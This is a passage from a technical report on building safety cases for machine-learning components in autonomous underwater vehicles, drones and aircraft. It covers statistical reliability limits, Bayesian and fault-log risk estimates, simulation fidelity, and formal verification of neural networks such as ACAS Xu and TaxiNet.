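King and Nair had heard of both methods but struggled to find examples of their use on real projects, particularly in defence, so they had to work out for themselves how to apply SACE. A lack of precedents also makes an assessor's job harder, because there is no accepted case to compare with a new one. The July 2026 edition of SACE revises the verification stage, but fuller examples are still to come from planned case studies. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. King and Nair's account is good evidence that a team can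 apply these methods to a large AUV, but it comes from the people who did the work and cannot show that their case was correct.

### Adelard's templates

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote safety case templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates cover five parts of a case: the safety requirements, the hazard analysis, a monitor that watches the learned component, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. Bloomfield and colleagues describe them as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, unlike a legal form that needs only names and dates. The sensor template supports its main claim with real and simulated trials and with evidence about how the developer built the component.

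Adelard's notation allows five kinds of step in an argument. An engineer can divide a claim into parts, make it more precise, calculate or prove a value, attach evidence, or substitute a claim about an equivalent object. Each step needs a side claim that justifies it. Suppose the pipeline detector finds the pipe in 999 of 1,000 test approaches and the developer claims the same rate for the North Sea. This is a substitution, and its side claim is that the test approaches are equivalent to real ones. The notation shows this side claim, which is the most doubtful statement in the case, in a separate box.

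Bloomfield and colleagues also include defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the AUV hit the dummy pipe. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the fact that every trial took place in clear water. The developer could answer the clear-water doubt by running trials in silt or by narrowing the claim to clear water. If neither is possible, the doubt stays in the case, where the pipeline operator can see it.

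AMLAS is better for planning a developer's work because it specifies what to produce at each stage, while Adelard's templates are more useful for challenging the resulting safety case. A survey company could use AMLAS to collect its evidence and then check each claim for defeaters.

### Confirmation bias and neat diagrams

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. A government-commissioned review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

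A diagram can make this worse because weak and strong inferences appear in identical boxes. The diagrams in both approaches described here also leave out some of the doubt. Paterson and colleagues say that developers may need a separate argument that their description of the environment is good enough, but they omit these arguments from the scoping diagram to keep it clear. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims to save space, although they say that a real case would need them. A manager who looks only at the diagrams will miss these arguments and claims. The UK government's manual on military air-system safety cases distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, and a manager who reads only the report faces a similar problem.

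Defeaters partly address this, because they make the search for faults an explicit task. But if the developers write their own, they may choose doubts they already know how to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. For the pipeline AUV, the survey company could pay another team to argue that the vehicle will hit the pipe, and give that team access to the trial data.

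Independent review has the same aim, but its value depends on what the reviewers examine. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had supported the work without reading the key reports. Reviewers of a learned detector would need the test images and the training log as well as the diagram. Automation is unlikely to solve this soon. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) reports that the consensus at a York symposium was against using AI to develop safety arguments because of the consequences of a failure.

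Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby, combines defeaters and side claims with stricter rules for evidence. One of its ideas is to judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. Suppose a detector that copes with silt would pass a clear-water trial 99% of the time, and one that fails in silt would pass it 95% of the time. The ratio is 1.04, so a pass is almost no evidence that the detector copes with silt. If the figures for a trial in silt are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9, and a pass is much stronger evidence. A developer with a confirmation bias could collect hundreds of clear-water passes, but calculating the ratio would show how little they add.

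The probabilities in such a calculation are usually judgements, however, so a precise ratio can hide uncertainty just as a diagram can. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect that in many cases people will simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, raise a different objection that better calculation would not answer. They argue that assurance often concentrates on technical measures such as overall performance and neglects the people and organisations around the system.

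### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) credits safety cases and good safety management with fewer accidents and lower costs, and says that written records of safety decisions help when staff move on. These claims are plausible, but the MOD is justifying its own policy and gives no measurements to support them. Paterson and colleagues point to the use of safety cases in nuclear power, rail and defence. This shows that regulators find them useful, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

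Accident rates would be hard to interpret anyway. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The same reforms moved offshore safety to a different regulator and changed how companies managed their platforms, so nobody can credit any later improvement to safety cases alone.

The evidence so far is that people can use AMLAS. Teams have applied it to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and a wildfire alarm. The naval industry is also interested. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) lists a talk by Rajiv Murali of Thales on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues are running further case studies, which they expect to show whether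 the method is feasible and produces a clear case. They still regard it as an open question how to set precise safety metrics and justify the requirements on data.

A more direct experiment would be to plant known errors in a safety case for the pipeline detector, such as using test images from the same dives as the training images. Researchers could then give the case to two groups of reviewers, ask only one group to write defeaters, and count how many errors each group finds.

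## How much can tests and past missions show?

A survey company that reports 300 approaches to a dummy pipe without a strike can rule out, with 95% confidence, only strike rates above 1%. An AUV that strikes the pipe on average once in 100 approaches would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 safely. The pipeline operator in the earlier example wanted no more than one strike in 10,000 dives, or one in 100,000 approaches. Showing that by trial alone would take about 300,000 approaches, or 30,000 dives, without a strike.

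### Failure-free hours

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ T, or about 3 ÷ T.

To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence, a vehicle needs about 300,000 hours without failure. For 10⁻⁹, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, it needs about 3 billion hours, which would take 100 vehicles running day and night over 3,400 years. When missions are a better unit than hours, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit on p, the chance of loss per mission, after n missions without a loss. After 20 missions without a loss, p could still be nearly 14%.

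Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failure, we should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

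The formula also makes three assumptions that are often false for these vehicles: the failure rate is constant, test conditions match real use, and someone notices every failure. For example, if the pipeline detector misses a crack, probably nobody will notice.

Testing can feasibly demonstrate lower levels of reliability. For a suburban drone operation at SAIL IV, the risk model allows about one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours, and demonstrating this would take 30,000 hours without a loss of control. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day could complete these hours in a month. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He says standards are therefore unlikely to demand a number, and that a developer who merely follows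 the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while another part recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Testing is also quicker for a component that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could demonstrate even their extreme target in 16 days. They dismiss this case because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but a delivery drone chooses a landing spot only about once per flight. To show that it makes fewer than one dangerous choice in a million, a developer needs 3 million landing scenes without an error. At 6,000 flights a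 day, the drones would take 500 days to meet that many, while a computer could run the detector on stored images in about 83 hours. Collecting and correctly labelling images of 3 million different scenes would take far longer than running the test.

### After a failure

If one failure occurs during the test and the developer changes nothing, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7. Developers normally do fix the fault, however, so the hours before the fix were recorded on a slightly different vehicle. Reliability growth models still use those hours. They use the times between successive failures to estimate how long the repaired program will run before the next failure.

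Littlewood and Strigini applied one of these models to failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Further testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

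Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a small experimental program. The program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Such models usually assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and the two MK30s over Pendleton shut down their motors after a software update. The assumption is weaker still for neural networks, because retraining a detector on extra images of cables can change every weight in it, including those it uses to recognise ponds, whereas correcting one rule in a program leaves the other rules as they were. The developer can repeat the old tests on stored images, but flight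 hours with the old network are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Nobody relies on test hours alone. Engineers also know how a vehicle was built and how similar vehicles have performed, and Bayesian inference offers a way to combine that knowledge with the tests. They state their belief as probabilities before testing, then update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of surviving a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, as

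((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the earlier belief. If a is 1, b acts like extra failure-free hours that the engineers credit to the vehicle in advance. Suppose they want an even chance of a million more hours and can afford only 1,000 hours of testing. Then b has to be 999,000, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test began.

That much confidence is hard to justify from a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company that has used the same method on n products, all of which met their targets. If nobody had a prior opinion of how well the method works, they put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successful vehicles, that chance is six in seven. Applied to missions, the same formula gives a vehicle with 20 safe returns a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5%, of being lost on the next.

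Engineers also find it hard to state a complete belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that people can rarely assert a reliability claim with certainty, so expert judgement will still be needed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the expert, such as 90% confidence that the chance of losing the AUV is at most 1% per mission. Of all the complete beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

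Before any missions, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a vehicle that is certain to be lost. The chance of loss on the first mission is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or about 11%.

The first safe return rules out that case. After 20 safe returns, the most pessimistic belief consistent with the expert's 90% confidence assigns the remaining 10% to a vehicle with about a 6% chance of loss per mission. The chance of losing the AUV on the next mission is then about 1.2%, or 2.3% if the expert had been only 50% sure. These figures are chances of loss on the next mission, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% confidence limit of 14%. They do show that a modest belief and a modest number of missions can together support a useful claim that neither could support alone. But the calculation does not show whether the expert had good grounds for her 90% confidence, so the safety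 case has to justify that figure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and say they would now put more emphasis on this kind of confidence. They also deny having set fixed limits on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence its developers can collect. Where a target is out of reach, they suggest that society could openly accept a less strict one for the first years of a system's use. They see this as a decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

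### Autosub3's fault log

Research AUVs make too few dives, and disappear too rarely, for anyone to estimate the risk by counting losses. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, the inquiry into Autosub2's disappearance under the Fimbulisen recommended a reliability analysis before any later campaign. Its successor, Autosub3, had survived a long list of recorded faults, and the analysts used those instead of losses.

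In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) gave eight experts an AUV's history of 63 faults and incidents and asked them to estimate the probability that each would lead to the loss of the vehicle. Brito and colleagues then calculated the vehicle's chance of surviving a given distance using a Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The medical estimate drops each time a patient dies, whereas the AUV estimate counts each fault as a fraction of a loss.

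Suppose ten missions reached 30 km and one of them developed a fault there. If the experts give that fault a 0.7 probability of causing a loss under an ice shelf, the estimated chance of survival beyond 30 km is multiplied by 1 − 0.7 ÷ 10, or 0.93. If they give it a 0.001 probability of causing a loss in open water, the multiplier is 0.9999. Few missions go very far, so a single fault late in a long mission can lower the estimate sharply.

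Brito and colleagues applied the method to missions planned under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. Autosub3 returned from all six missions it made there, but this is a weak test of the forecast, because a vehicle with a 39% chance of being lost on each mission would still have a 5% chance of surviving six.

Other studies tried to describe the surroundings and the crew in more detail. Griffiths and colleagues described a risk model in 2009 for four environments, from open water to ice shelves, based on 67 faults and the judgements of 13 experts, three from within the project. Griffiths and Brito, in *Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, used a network of linked probabilities to separate the effect of sea ice on the vehicle from its effect on the ship that has to recover it. Loh, Brito and colleagues (2019), in *A Fuzzy‐Based Risk Assessment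 Framework for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Under‐Ice Missions*, used fuzzy logic, which can work with judgements such as "fairly likely" in place of exact numbers. They take a sensitivity analysis to show that the method is valid, but it shows how the answer changes with the inputs, and the answer can change sensibly and still be wrong. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* criticises earlier methods for focusing on the machine and neglecting human and organisational influences. That criticism fits Autosub3, whose team once misconfigured a sensor.

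All these methods depend on the log, and people log hardware faults more reliably than a learned detector's errors. They record a flooded antenna or a jammed propeller. But if the detector misses the pipe for three seconds while the AUV is drifting away from it, the miss does no harm and probably nobody records it. To use Brito and colleagues' method on the pipeline AUV, the survey company would have to replay recorded images after each dive and log every miss, including the harmless ones.

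Delivery drones have the opposite problem: they make many flights, but little data about them is public. A service with 6,000 flights a day makes about 2.2 million a year, so the crashes at Richardson and Huntington Woods would suggest a rate of about one per million flights in 2026, with an upper limit near three. This estimate could be too high or too low, because news reports may miss crashes that damage only the drone, and the daily figure may not hold for the whole year. An operator could publish a much better estimate, with flight hours, software versions and every emergency landing. The emergency landings would be the most useful data, because they are more common than crashes and often start with the same faults.

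### Weighting failures by expected use

A mission record covers the vehicle as a whole. A developer also wants to know how often the detector itself will fail, and usually estimates this from its error rate on a set of test images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues object, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, that the test set rarely matches the conditions of real use, covers a tiny fraction of possible images, and doesn't show whether a slight change to an image would change the result.

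*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a model developed at the University of Liverpool to address these objections. The model divides all possible inputs into small cells, estimates the detector's failure rate in each cell, and weights that rate by how often the vehicle will meet inputs from that cell. The sum of the weighted rates is the estimated chance that the detector will get the next input wrong.

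A version with only three cells shows the effect of the weights. The figures are invented for the pipeline AUV.

| Water | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Turbid | 25% | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Silted | 5% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00132 |

Silted water makes up a twentieth of the AUV's use but about three quarters of its failures. Eliminating every failure in clear water would lower the total by 5%, whereas halving the failure rate in silt would lower it by 38%. The total is also sensitive to the weights. If silt made up 10% of use and clear water 65%, the total would rise by three quarters with no change in the detector.

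This is easy to miss with an ordinary test set. If a developer draws 1,000 test images in proportion to use, about 50 will show silted water, and more than a third of such test sets would contain no failure in silt. Testing silt heavily and then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use is better.

The real model uses far smaller cells. Dong and colleagues assume that the pixel values of images with different correct labels differ by at least a certain amount. They estimate this amount from the data and make the cells small enough that each should have only one correct label. To find the weights, they place a small hump of probability around each recorded input and add the humps together. To find a cell's failure rate, they generate random variations within it and count the errors.

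In a demonstration with points on a square, this produced 62,500 cells. The cells' failure rates had a plain average of 0.30% but a weighted average of 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes in the part of the square where points were most common. The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted figure. Dong and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the network copes well with small changes to its inputs. Another possible explanation is how the model handles cells with no recorded data. These cells have no labels, so the model decides the correct label by a vote among the network's own predictions. If the network mistakes a half-buried pipe for seabed throughout a cell, the vote will make "seabed" the correct answer and the model will record no failures there.

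### The simulated AUV

Dong and colleagues also tried the model on a simulated inspection vehicle based on the BlueROV2, a small commercial robot. The vehicle followed a route through a virtual copy of a laboratory wave tank and had to recognise a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. Its detector was YOLOv3, an earlier member of the same family as the detector on the Mini-Girona. The team used a hazard analysis to trace how misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to a structure.

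Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, too many to divide into cells, so a second network compressed it to eight. Dong and colleagues then estimated the weights from the compressed images and tested a random sample of cells. The weights were fairly even, so the weighted and unweighted failure rates were close. The trial therefore shows that the calculation can be done for an AUV's camera but gives little evidence of whether the weights help. Training the detector on images altered to provoke mistakes lowered the estimated failure rate. But on a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, the same technique cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a drop this large could make the detector less reliable overall.

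The compression is a concern for real water, where background haze often makes an image difficult. Dong and colleagues report that the compression preserved the main features of the objects and blurred the less important background. If the eight numbers leave out the haze, the model cannot weight silted water separately.

The result depends on seven assumptions. Besides those about distances, single labels and voting, Dong and colleagues assume that the data reflect real use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, that the estimates are independent of each other, and that sampling only some of the cells is the main source of uncertainty. They acknowledge that the assumption about the data may fail, since developers usually collect training images in balanced numbers, and that independence is hard to justify. They cover only classification, not where the detector places an object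 or how quickly it reports it. For the pipeline AUV, the model gives a failure rate for one random image, so the survey company would still have to work out the rate for a whole approach, where misses tend to come in runs.

Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the AUV with the divers and remotely controlled robots that do the same work now, but note that there may be too little data on how often those fail. They urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

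### What simulation adds

Simulation can help with the problem of the 3 billion hours, because computers can now run more missions than any fleet could complete. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has eased the purely statistical limit. But the main doubts are then about the simulator and the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

Suppose the pipeline AUV completes 3 million simulated approaches without a strike. Inside the simulator, the upper limit on its strike rate is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something, such as lamplight scattered by silt, that would make the real AUV strike the pipe once in 100 approaches. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one strike in 10,000 approaches, to the expected strike rate, which is 100 times the simulated limit. Running another 3 million simulated approaches would not reduce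 it.

Dong and colleagues say that developers who rely on simulation must justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios, and check it with at least some real-world testing. They trained their own detector on images of a simulated pool and tested it in a simulated tank. If the simulated pool and tank both left out the same effect of real water, the test would not reveal the omission. They planned to follow up with a real vehicle in a physical wave tank with adjustable waves and lighting.

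To check a simulator fairly, the developer must write down its predictions before the real trial. If the simulator predicts that the detector will miss the pipe on 2% of approaches through silt, then 200 real approaches should produce about four misses. Three or five would be consistent with the prediction, but 15 would discredit the simulator for that kind of water. The same check is useless for a predicted rate of one in 100,000, because 200 approaches would almost certainly produce no misses even if the true rate were ten times higher.

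Real trials can therefore confirm how often common failures happen, but for rare ones the developer has to compare what leads up to them between real and simulated runs. For the AUV, this includes the range at which the detector first reports the pipe, the error in its estimated distance, and the distance the vehicle needs to stop. All three can be measured each time the vehicle approaches the pipe, even if nothing goes wrong. The developer should also compare which images the detector gets wrong, because matching scores can be a coincidence. A detector might find the pipe in 96% of both real and simulated images, but miss it behind silt in the sea and against bright sand in the simulator.

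The details a simulator needs to reproduce depend on the sensor. A sonar simulator that calculates only direct echoes will leave out the false objects that indirect echoes create. A drone simulator that draws every cable at least one pixel wide would make the 1 cm cable in the earlier example five times too thick at 120 m. The detector could then find every simulated cable and still miss the real one.

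## What can be proved about a neural network that steers a vehicle?

Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once, including those between the inputs that engineers test. The engineer writes down a region X and a property, and a program tries to show that the network's output has that property for every x in X. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property) or no answer in the time allowed. A proof holds however often each input occurs, so it avoids the statistical limits on what test hours can show. But someone has to express both the region and the property as formulas.

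### Bounding a two-neuron network

The toy landing network from the discussion of code coverage is small enough to verify by hand. Here a is the steepness of the ground, b is its contrast, and the drone lands if y is greater than zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂

Engineers call the function max(0, x) a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Suppose that ponds have a steepness between 0 and 0.1 and a contrast between 0.8 and 1. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. 2a − b lies between −1 and −0.6, so h₁ is zero, and h₂ lies between 0.7 and 1. The output y is therefore between −1 and −0.4, and the drone rejects every spot in the region. The altered network, with +2 in place of −2, would output between 2.4 and 3, and the drone would land on every spot in the region. Verification catches this fault, which complete code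 coverage missed, but only if someone thinks to check the range of inputs that ponds produce.

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the drone accepts every lawn with a and b both between 0.2 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 0 and 0.8 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so its lower bound on y is 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the proof fails. The bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach their maximum on the same lawn. For h₁ to reach 0.8, a must be 0.5 and b must be 0.2, while for h₂ to reach 0.3, a must be 0.2 and b must be 0.5.

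Splitting the problem by which neurons are active removes the contradiction. Within each case the network is a simple linear formula:

| Case | Output y | Lowest y in the region |
|---|---|---|
| b ≤ a | 1 − 2a + b | 0.2 |
| a ≤ b ≤ 2a | 1 − b | 0.5 |
| b ≥ 2a | 1 + 2a − 2b | 0.4 |

The drone therefore accepts every lawn in the region. But a proof by cases can need up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. The developer could instead split the input ranges. Halving both gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic proves the property in each. For an image of 128 pixels, halving every pixel's range would give about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes.

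Most leading tools delay splitting by using sloping bounds. Over the lawn region, each ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, so

h₁ ≤ (8/9)(2a − b + 0.1) and h₂ ≤ ½(b − a) + 0.15.

Substituting these into the output gives y ≥ 0.611 − 0.778a − 0.111b. The lowest value of this bound is 0.167, when a and b are both 0.5. One pass proves the property without any splitting, because the formula expresses both neurons in terms of the same a and b. In a deep network, the errors of these lines build up from layer to layer, and the tools still have to split some cases.

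### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu is a newer system of this kind for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a grid of encounters in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which might be too large for the memory available on certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

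Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs and scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous instruction determine which of the 45 networks is used. Engineers had tested the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also produces scores for encounters that fall between the simulated ones.

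*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It starts with a trial solution that may violate some of the ReLU equations, then fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after fixing that neuron's equation five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. The table shows some of the results.

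| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
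| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The property was written without accounting for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous instruction. It was hard to write down the right property even with five inputs that have a clear physical meaning.

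These networks were prototypes, and researchers are still working on the compression. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, networks alone do not reproduce the tables exactly. One proposed remedy is a hybrid design called Safety Net, meant to save memory while guaranteeing that the stored advice stays correct.

### What tools could verify in 2026

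Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. These are some of the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Numbers per input | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
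| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu verification problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They used graphics processors, which account for part of the gain in speed.

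VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winning tool proved every VGG-16 property it was given. Size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Difficulty also depends on how much of the input a property allows to change, and some of the VGG-16 properties allowed changes to only one pixel. The traffic sign networks have fewer than 2 million parameters, but the tool found counterexamples to most of their properties. These counterexamples show weaknesses in the networks rather than in the tool. Nearly all the networks' weights are +1 or −1 to save memory and power, which would also appeal to makers of small drones.

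The YOLO result is the most relevant to the pipeline AUV, whose detector could belong to the same family. The benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property required at least one box to still identify the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. Ladner and colleagues do not mention a limit on the width of that box, which an AUV would need if it used the box to estimate distance.

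Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. In one example, a network classified 84% of small test photographs correctly. For 66%, a verification tool could prove that the answer would stay correct even if every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classified only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. A drone maker would be unlikely to accept a network that misclassifies 43% of ordinary images.

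### The network, the vehicle and the surroundings

Each steering command changes what the camera sees next, so a proof about one image does not show that a vehicle stays on course. Closed-loop verification covers the network, the vehicle and its surroundings together over time. One method divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the commands the network could give, and equations of motion then give the cells the vehicle could reach next. A starting cell is safe if no chain of cells leads from it to an unsafe one. If a chain exists, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may include movements the vehicle would never make.

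The best-known example is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* also includes automatic taxiing with Boeing as a use case. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues verified a controller for the same task on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s.

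Researchers could not write a formula describing every image that looks like a runway, so they trained a second network, a generator, to draw the images. It takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that account for differences along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller, which steers the aircraft, produces a single network with four inputs, few enough to divide the range of possible inputs into cells. The researchers proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move close to the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator could produce.

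The proof depends on several simplifications. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images of a 200 m stretch of one runway, and the equations of motion assume constant speed and no sideslip. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the researchers reduced 200 × 360 pixel colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale and replaced their first generator with a simpler one to make the analysis tractable. Sydney Katz and colleagues also measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image. That check can reveal a poor generator, but not whether the training images omitted conditions such as a wet runway.

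*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of controller, searched for sequences of small image disturbances and found some that steered the aircraft off the taxiway. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only images the generator can produce, because the disturbed images may not be among them. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for a network this small. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 problems about a taxiing controller joined to a generator in this way.

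For the pipeline AUV, a closed-loop proof could start from an assumed limit on the detector's error. Let x be the vehicle's sideways distance from the pipe. Suppose that once a second the detector estimates x with an error of at most E, the vehicle moves back by a fraction g of that estimate, and the current pushes it sideways by at most D. Then

|next x| ≤ (1 − g)|x| + gE + D.

With g = 0.2, E = 0.5 m and D = 0.1 m, a vehicle within 1 m of the pipe's line stays within 1 m, because 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. One that starts 3 m away is within 1.1 m after 14 seconds. A monitor could use such a bound to decide when to intervene.

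The steering is easy to prove here because the proof assumes a limit on the detector's error, E. If the detector mistakes a cable 3 m away for the pipe even once, the vehicle could be 1.5 m off course a second later. To complete the proof, the developer would have to show that the detector's error never exceeds 0.5 m on any image of a pipeline.

### Silt, rounding and faulty tools

The set of all pipeline images has no mathematical definition, so most proofs about networks that process camera images start from one image with a known label. They show that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer, a property called local robustness. Changing each of VGG-16's 150,528 input values by at most one level gives about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ different images. A proof can cover all of them, but they look the same to a person. If the network misclassifies the original image, the proof shows only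 that it gives the same wrong answer for the others.

Other properties can be stated without defining a pipeline. Collins Aerospace provided the competition with networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. One of the properties is that the prediction moves consistently in one direction as the sensor readings shift. The AUV's developer could similarly require the estimated distance to a pipe to fall as its image gets wider. Such proofs are useful evidence for learning assurance, but they cannot show that the detector finds the pipe.

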